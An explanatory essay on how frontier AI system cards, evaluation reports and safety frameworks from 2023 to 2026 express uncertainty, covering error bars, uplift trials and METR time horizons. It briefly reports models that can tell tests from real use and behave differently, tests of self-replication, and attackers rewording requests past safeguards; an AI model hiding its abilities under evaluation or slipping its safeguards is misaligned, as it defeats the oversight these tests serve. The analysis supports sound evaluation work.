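# How frontier AI risk documents have expressed uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

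## What kinds of uncertainty can a risk document report?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, several governments and an international panel of scientists publish documents about how dangerous these models are, including whether one could break into a computer network, act against its developer's wishes, or help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure these dangers directly, because the catastrophes have not happened, the tests only approximate them, and new models arrive every few months. Since 2023, the documents have expressed this uncertainty with error bars, ranges, statements of confidence and phrases such as "cannot rule out", often together. These statements matter because a company may release a model, or a government may decide not to intervene, based on one qualified sentence.

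Most of the documents come from developers. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other leading companies now publish them too, though Google calls them "model cards". Their readers include customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. Much of a typical card concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies built on such thresholds in late 2023. To judge whether a model has reached one, developers often measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's performance on a harmful task over working without it. A risk report is a newer kind of document in which a developer goes beyond listing test results and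 argues for an overall level of risk from its models. Anthropic published a pilot version in October 2025, on the danger of sabotage by its own models.

Government institutes test many of the same models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up a counterpart in its Department of Commerce. The institutes work by agreement with developers, often before a model's release, and write mainly for officials and the developer concerned. They usually give the public a summary, and the British institute published its first in May 2024.

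The International AI Safety Report differs from the other documents because its writers review evidence and run no tests of their own. The nations that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the series (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with full discretion over its content, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). The report is intended for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International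 AI safety report 2026*, summary page).

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts have long divided uncertainty into two kinds, aleatory and epistemic. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review of some 370 publications, defines aleatory uncertainty as the randomness in a system that would remain even if the analyst knew everything about it. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's lack of knowledge, such as missing data, bad measurements, or a wrong model of how causes lead to effects. A language model's answers have aleatory uncertainty because the model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same question may draw a correct laboratory protocol on one try and a useless one on the next. More trials give a better estimate of how often each happens, but they cannot determine what the next answer will be.

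These two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. People can manage chance by building in margins and backups, and they can reduce gaps in factual knowledge by investigating. Kutej and Rass also identify a third condition, which they call ignorance, where the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and an analyst cannot sensibly give even a range.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse for AI risk documents. Nearly everything a developer does not know about a model's dangers is epistemic, and the ways to resolve these unknowns have little in common. For example, recruiting more test subjects would not show whether a safety filter will withstand a determined attacker. A finer list separates uncertainty into seven kinds, according to what would resolve each one.

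### Seven ways for one sentence to be wrong

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "The model does not significantly help novices make a pathogen," and bases this claim on a trial of forty people with no training in biology. Each person spends two weeks in a laboratory trying to grow a harmless microbe that stands in for a dangerous one. Twenty can use the model and the internet, and the other twenty can use only the internet. Five people succeed with the model and three succeed without it.

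To a statistician, "significantly" means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but to a security official it means that the help is large enough to matter. Kutej and Rass call this kind of doubt ambiguity and treat it as one expression of epistemic uncertainty, but no experiment will resolve it. Before weighing the evidence, the writer has to say which meaning applies and, if it is the official's, how much help counts.

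*Sampling uncertainty* is doubt that arises because a test had few runs, questions or participants. The success rates here are 25% and 15%, a difference of 10 percentage points. With twenty people in each group, the usual 95% interval around that difference runs from about −15 to +35 points. The trial is compatible with a model that hinders novices and with one that more than triples their chances of success. The difference is not statistically significant, but we can conclude very little about the model from that. If the developer had found the same two rates with 400 people in each group, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 4.5 to 15.5 points, and the difference would have been statistically significant.

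*Elicitation uncertainty* is doubt about whether the test drew out the model's full ability. Perhaps the participants wrote poor prompts, the model refused half their questions, or nobody connected it to the search tools and biological software that a patient user would have added. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the report, also warns that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A developer can reduce this doubt by repeating the trial with a version trained not to refuse, better tools and expert coaching, and by checking whether the model underperforms when it has signs that it is being tested. Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less able than it is.

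*Transfer uncertainty* is doubt about whether a test result carries over to the real world. The stand-in microbe may be easier or harder to grow than the pathogen. An attacker might persist for a year rather than the volunteers' two weeks, but without their stocked laboratory and safety officer. The test could therefore overstate or understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch the "evaluation gap", and Computer Weekly quotes their warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.) A longer trial under rougher conditions, using a microbe that specialists judge to be about as difficult as the pathogen, would help narrow the gap. So would records of how well earlier test results matched what people went on to do with earlier models.

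*Threat-model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the assumed route from a capability to a catastrophe is correct and complete. The developer has assumed that a lone beginner follows a protocol at the bench and is stopped, if at all, by lack of skill. Suppose instead that most beginners fail earlier, at obtaining materials, and that the model is good at helping with that. The trial supplied the materials, so it could not have detected this help, and the sentence would be false however many people took part. Or suppose that the main threat is a trained biologist who lacks one specialised technique. Then the sentence might be true, but readers would be wrong to be reassured by it. To reduce this kind of doubt, a developer would study past attempts at biological attack, have outside specialists map the steps of several routes, and test the model's help at each step.

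*Safeguard uncertainty* is doubt about how well protections would hold in use. It arises when a developer tests the model as sold, with its filters and trained refusals in place. A finding that the model "does not help" then applies only to the model with those protections working, and an attacker who finds a wording that gets past them has a more helpful model. In another passage quoted by Computer Weekly, Bengio and colleagues judge it "unclear" whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. Developers can gather evidence by paying specialists to try to break the protections, rewarding outsiders who succeed, and monitoring real traffic for attempts that got through. Safeguard uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about elicitation because both concern what a refusal hides. Testing the model with its refusals removed tells a developer about the underlying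 ability, but not about whether the refusals would have held.

*Forecast uncertainty* is doubt about what future models will be able to do, and when. A finding about today's model may not hold for next year's, which matters to a government reader planning for next year. It may not even hold for the same model, which can become more useful as people build tools around it. Developers can reduce this uncertainty, but only so far, by tracking results across successive models, retesting on a schedule, and comparing their old predictions with what happened. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the International AI Safety Report leaves several paths open to 2030, including a slowdown or plateau. Computer Weekly quotes the report as calling the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain".

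The last kind of uncertainty, *ignorance*, is the possibility of outcomes that nobody has listed. It can't be illustrated with a specific example, because naming an outcome lists it. In the trial, it would be some form of help, or some consequence of help, that the designers had not thought to record. Targeted tests can't reduce ignorance, because they need a known outcome to test for. Open-ended exploration of the model, incident reports from real use and reviewers from unfamiliar fields may reveal an outcome that belonged on the list. The uncertainty about that outcome then becomes a different kind, because people can map how it might happen, debate it and test it. The outcomes that remain unlisted call for a margin of safety, but no measurement can determine how wide it should be.

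Under the older division, only sampling uncertainty has much to do with chance. Even there, a larger trial removes most of the doubt about the average, leaving the chance variation between individual novices. Elicitation, transfer, threat-model, safeguard and forecast uncertainty are mostly epistemic. Ignorance is a separate category, as Kutej and Rass have it. These distinctions matter most when a document reports a number. An error bar around the 10 points covers only sampling uncertainty, and it would be just as narrow if the filters were worthless.

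### Why disagreement is a sign of uncertainty

Two biosecurity specialists might read about the trial and disagree about whether to accept the developer's sentence. This list does not count their disagreement as an eighth kind of uncertainty, though some scholars of climate science do treat expert disagreement as a separate kind. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, lists "conflict uncertainty", which arises when experts interpret the evidence differently, alongside uncertainty that comes from the construction of computer models.

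Kutej and Rass take the other view and list conflicting expert judgements among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. Their treatment suits AI risk documents better, because one can ask the two specialists why they differ. The one who rejects the sentence may think forty people too few, which is a disagreement about sampling. She may think the microbe too hard to grow, which is a disagreement about transfer, or she may have seen colleagues talk their way past the filters. Each of these reasons falls under one of the seven kinds of uncertainty, so one can tell what evidence would bear on it. If the two agree on every fact and differ only over how much help the public should tolerate, their disagreement is about values rather than uncertainty, and no trial will settle it.

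Two experts sometimes share all the evidence and still weigh it differently, and neither can name a finding that would change the other's mind. Even then, the uncertainty is about how dangerous the model is. Their disagreement reflects that uncertainty, but it can disappear while the uncertainty remains, for example if only one of them is invited. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) cautions that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion starts. A risk document should therefore report disagreement and the reasons for it, but a lack of disagreement does little to show that the danger is well understood.

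### How likely, and how well supported

The seven kinds classify doubts by their source. The strength of a doubt is a separate matter and involves two distinct ideas, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is judged to be, and confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is. For example, a coin tossed ten thousand times and a coin still in its wrapper might both get a 50% probability of heads, but the first figure rests on much more evidence.

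The best-known attempt to write both down comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its authors faced the problem that Bengio and colleagues now face, of summarising a large and uneven literature for people who must act on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave them two scales, which the panel used for its fifth assessment report and again for its sixth. (The British government has a scale of its own for intelligence analysts, the probability yardstick.) The likelihood scale ties each term to a band of probability:

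| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their edges are meant to be fuzzy. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They also note evidence that readers interpret the terms differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. The scale is awkward for catastrophes, because an epidemic with a 30% chance of happening counts as "unlikely".

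Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors base it on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises as evidence and agreement improve, but no formula converts the nine possible combinations into confidence levels. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings. Authors must also leave a "traceable account" of how they reached their verdict. The guidance states explicitly that confidence should not be read as a probability.

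The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) states with "high confidence" that the world's surface has warmed faster in the half-century since 1970 than in any earlier 50-year period for at least two thousand years. An example of a likelihood statement is the panel's 2013 finding, quoted in Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), that greenhouse gases contributed a warming "likely to be between 0.5°C and 1.3°C" from 1951 to 2010. The second statement has no confidence term. Under the guidance, authors may omit the term when confidence is high or very high, and in general they should assign a likelihood to an event only when confidence is at one of those levels.

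Under those rules, the developer's invented sentence could not include a probability. One trial with forty people is limited evidence, and if all the specialists consulted accepted the result, the label might be "limited evidence, high agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues describe a scale of increasing precision. The invented trial, with its interval from −15 to +35, is at the lowest level, where assessors cannot tell whether the model helps or hinders, and they explain what the answer depends on. With better evidence, they can give the direction of the effect, then its order of magnitude, then a range. They assign a probability only near the top of the scale, and at the very top they give a full distribution, showing how probable each amount of uplift is.

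The two scales have proved hard to use together. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood 2020) notes that critics found the framework inconsistently applied in the fifth report and its distinctions unclear. A finding on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, shows part of the problem. The panel, in aoft-quoted passage that Dethier also cites, put it "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C with high confidence, and "very unlikely" above 6°C with medium confidence. But if at least 66% of the probability lies inside the lower range, then no more than about a third can lie above 6°C, and that conclusion should also have high confidence. Warming above 6°C therefore seems to have two levels of confidence, high and medium.

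Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this. Dethier criticizes the likelihoods themselves. Some come from classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value nine times in ten over the long run. Others come from Bayesian statistics, where the 90% is a degree of belief, revised in light of evidence. The IPCC sometimes combines the two for a single quantity, and sometimes lowers a result from "very likely" to "likely" to allow for errors that the calculation missed. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to the best method available, which is not enough to justify using the figure directly in a cost-benefit calculation.

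Bradley, Helgeson and Hill have proposed a repair that attaches confidence to the probability claim instead of the outcome. One can then be highly confident that the chance of something is below a third and only moderately confident that it is below a tenth, because the vaguer claim is safer. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, which criticises the proposal, describes the method as collecting the probability distributions that the evidence allows, sorting them by plausibility, and widening the set as the required confidence rises. It objects that for most climate variables nobody has such a collection, and that there is no principled way to rank its members. In their reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), Bradley, Helgeson and Hill deny that the proposal depends on that procedure, and add that the IPCC's sixth assessment used a version of it anyway. The objection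 seems to count more against the procedure than against the trade-off between confidence and precision. A developer that saw five of twenty novices succeed cannot rank probability distributions in any serious way, but it can still say that it is more confident the true rate is under a half than that it is under a third.

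## How do the documents report chance variation in test results?

Five of the twenty novices in the invented trial succeeded with the model's help. That rate of 25% is a point estimate, a single best guess at the rate among all the similar people who might have taken part. Another twenty novices would probably have given a different estimate. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from one sample to the next. For a success rate p in n independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 9.7 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 6% to 44%. If the developer repeated the trial many times, roughly 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate, or somewhat fewer with samples this small. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people, because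 the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

To test whether the difference between two groups is statistically significant, an analyst assumes that the model has no effect and calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. A trial as small as the invented one can easily produce a non-significant result even when the model helps a good deal.

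### When a model never succeeds

If a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time, the formula above gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible. Miller (2024) gives the same formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* but intends it for tests with many questions. It is unreliable when the measured success rate is at or near 0% or 100%.

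A better method starts from the true success rate, p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is about 14%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 14%, which is a good deal weaker than "the model never succeeded" sounds. The bound falls slowly as the failures accumulate:

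| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, but over 100 attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone attacking a computer network can often try again within minutes, whereas a failed laboratory culture may set the work back by weeks. Twenty runs at one task also bound the model's success rate only on that task, and they barely test its chances at a slightly different one.

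### Miller's advice on error bars

Evan Miller of Anthropic wrote his paper because AI researchers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. He treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The score estimates the model's skill on the whole pool, and the standard error estimates how much the score would vary with a different draw of questions. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score.

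His other recommendations concern mistakes that a simple error bar does not show. Questions often come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

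Asking a model the same question several times helps only up to a point. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per question reduces the second term but not the first. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds without adding questions. Miller also warns against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to make results look steadier. This changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

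When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so this cancels out much of the variation. Miller also recommends doing a power analysis before running a test, to calculate how large a sample is needed to detect a difference of a given size.

This advice suits a test of several thousand mathematics problems better than most tests of dangerous abilities. A developer may have only thirty questions about weapons. If specialists chose each one because it seemed important, rather than drawing them at random, it is hard to say what larger pool the questions represent. An error bar is still useful because it shows how uncertain a result from thirty questions is, but its exact width is less reliable.

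### OpenAI's study of biological threats

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes one of the earliest large trials of uplift and reports statistical significance instead of an interval. In the trial, 100 people worked on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

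Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". Its statement of the findings gave no interval for any of the four numbers.

Whether OpenAI's study found a statistically significant difference depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons will appear significant by chance where no real difference exists. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants would make fifty comparisons, so each p-value would have to fall below 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had assessed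 only total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly to the correction, because without it the study would have found that the chatbot could help people create biological threats.

The correction is sound practice for someone searching fifty results for anything that stands out. But OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", an early warning that a model had become dangerous. For that purpose, as OpenAI acknowledged, a missed danger could be far worse than the false alarms that many statistical methods aim to prevent. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by naming total accuracy as its main measure before the trial began. Choosing that measure afterwards because it gives a significant result would be the practice that corrections are meant to prevent.

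The trial was also small for its purpose. With 25 people in each group being compared, the model would have to raise scores by about 0.7 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result at the usual threshold, according to a standard power calculation. At the 0.1% threshold, it would have to raise them by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect in research on people. OpenAI conceded that the trial could detect only very large effects. The company stopped at 100 participants partly because each extra one would be another person who had practised looking up how to make a biological threat.

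An interval would have been more useful to readers than either verdict because it would have shown the largest uplift consistent with the data, though not how much uplift is dangerous. OpenAI tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The company said it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful.

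### The weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 measures uplift as the average score of people who had the model divided by the average score of people who did not. Anthropic's analysis put the acceptable level of uplift at 2.8 times or less, and judged that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

Participants in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for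 Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

The three averages have error bars, but the two uplift figures, which Anthropic compared with its thresholds, have none. Nor did Anthropic explain in its account of the trial what the ± stood for. It might be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% interval, or the standard error. A rough interval for the Opus 4 uplift can be worked out under each reading, assuming nine people per group and using the usual approximation for a ratio:

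| If "±" means | Approximate 95% interval for the uplift of 2.53 |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 times |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 times |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 times |

All three ranges include the line at 2.8. With the last range, the data cannot even rule out that the model made people perform worse, or that the uplift was far above the level of significant additional risk. Ratios are especially unstable when the denominator is small and uncertain. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 2.9 times and crossed the line. Anthropic recognised that the result was too close to call and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. But a reader who sees only "2.53" and "2.8" cannot tell whether the gap between them is large or trivial.

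Elsewhere, the card includes error bars for some results but not others. It reports that Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% ± 0.30% of plainly forbidden requests, based on tens of thousands of prompts. The text gives several biology results without error bars, although Anthropic compared those with thresholds too. On one set of virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on a measure that takes the best of five attempts. Anthropic counted a score above 0.80 as evidence of dangerous ability, and the text doesn't show whether another five attempts would have scored below that threshold.

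In another test, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, where 27 was the level of concern. Anthropic gave no error bar, but a simple formula gives an interval of roughly 34% to 69%. That is below the threshold of about 80%, so an error bar would not have changed the conclusion. It would have helped readers compare Opus 4 with the previous model, which scored 18 and which Anthropic described as slightly better. A difference of one question out of 33 is too small to show which model is better. Anthropic did warn that human grading made the scores unreliable, and the simple formula does not account for that variation.

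More recent summaries rely heavily on comparisons in words. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised its hacking tests by saying that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. For a claim like this about differences between models, Miller would want the average difference on each test and its standard error.

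Biological risk has become harder to study with large samples. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic now tests whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Few people have that expertise, so trials with human experts will probably stay small and their intervals wide.

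### METR's time horizons

The most closely watched intervals in the field come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes about six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results,

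probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, a method that uses the data to imitate repeating the whole study. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a computer randomly redraws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve each time, and the spread of the results gives the interval. This takes account of Miller's point about related questions, which matters a great deal here because most of the variation lies between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another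 third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running each task fifty times would therefore barely narrow the interval.

These intervals have grown very wide. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a few months later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said she did not take the specific number literally. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted her colleague David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

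The main cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the collection. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, points out that very few of METR's 228 tasks are long. None exceeds 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve past the data. The lower limit is more certain because many shorter tasks support it, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

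With so few long tasks, a few can change the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing five research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour for tasks that OpenAI's model must solve without writing out its reasoning, because the model was close to solving all of them.

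Even an interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours omits some of the doubt. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. For 29% of the tasks, however, it had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's figure, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, which leaves a fifth of them further off than that. Its own analysis separates what the intervals include from what they omit:

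| Source of doubt | Estimated effect on recent models' 50% horizons | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the collection contains | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | No |

METR noted that reasonable alternative analyses mostly gave results inside the existing intervals, partly because those intervals are so wide. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that random errors in human times widen the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error could have a larger effect. If METR's professionals were consistently faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried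 a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR expects that correcting for noise would lower them. The horizons' doubling time is much steadier. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out when they are compared.

Nguyen and Fithian question what the hours mean. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Error bars on the number of hours would not show this difference.

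### What an interval leaves out

All these intervals describe only sampling uncertainty, and METR's omit some of that, because a task's length is uncertain when it is based on only a few human timings. They don't account for the possibility that the test measured the wrong thing. If a model can do 40% of a set of dangerous tasks when an expert sets it up well, but poor instructions hold it to 20% in testing, a developer who ran 1,000 trials would report an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. More trials would narrow the interval around 20%, even though the model can do 40%.

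The Claude Opus 4 card reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of simple, openly forbidden requests, as judged by an automatic grader. This narrow interval does not cover safeguard and transfer uncertainty, which includes how often the model would hold out against a real attacker, who would disguise the request or break it into innocent-looking pieces. The weapons-planning trial had much wider error bars, but it was also text-based. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It added that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

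OpenAI's biology study had similar gaps. Participants could not use GPT-4 with browsing or data-analysis tools, which might have made it more helpful, so the study probably understated what the model could do, a form of elicitation uncertainty. They also had only five hours and never entered a laboratory, which adds uncertainty about transfer. OpenAI listed these limitations separately from its statistics, so a careful reader can tell the different doubts apart. They are harder to distinguish in the headline finding of "at most a mild uplift", because that phrase covers both the small sample and everything the study did not test.

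METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work because they are well specified and a computer can score most of them. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Adding equally tidy tasks would narrow the interval for the time horizon, but it wouldn't show how a model handles untidy work.

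## What does a developer mean by saying it cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

Since 2023, developers deciding whether to release a model have sorted models into levels to judge which are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. When the evidence has left a model's level unclear, they have tended to say that they "cannot rule out" the higher level, and to act as though it applied.

### The first risk levels

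OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes the model's dangers in ordinary prose, without assigning risk levels. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this. "Probably" expresses a vague likelihood. The only indication of the quality of the evidence is that OpenAI called the test preliminary.

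OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangers, and warned that its way of choosing them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. It was openly admitting ignorance, in the sense that there might be outcomes nobody had listed.

Six months later, Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, modelling them loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards it calls for. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic defined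 a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also noted that the comparison with biology is weak at the higher ASLs because they describe systems that nobody has built, while even the highest biosafety levels apply to germs that exist.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, with four levels for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For CBRN weapons the levels were roughly these:

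| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine |
| Medium | Meaningfully help an existing expert to create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or meaningfully help someone with basic training to create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or do the whole job without human intervention |

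OpenAI committed to rating each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the second rating was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the second rating was "high" or lower.

Each of these words combines severity, likelihood and confidence, which an IPCC author would state separately. The "expert" route to "High" is largely about severity, because a new weapon might kill more people than a known one. The "basic training" route is about likelihood, because it greatly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell which route applied or how good the evidence was. A model that clearly helped novices in a large trial could get the same label as one whose tests were inconclusive.

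OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were "speculative", but that warning covers the whole scale and does not accompany each rating. Its sample scorecard, filled in only as an illustration, oddly rates the risk from "unknown unknowns" as "Low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI had said its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete, and had sensibly promised to keep looking for new ones. Nobody can know that the risk from unlisted dangers is low, but a grid with a box for every risk encourages people to enter a rating anyway.

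### How a test can rule something out

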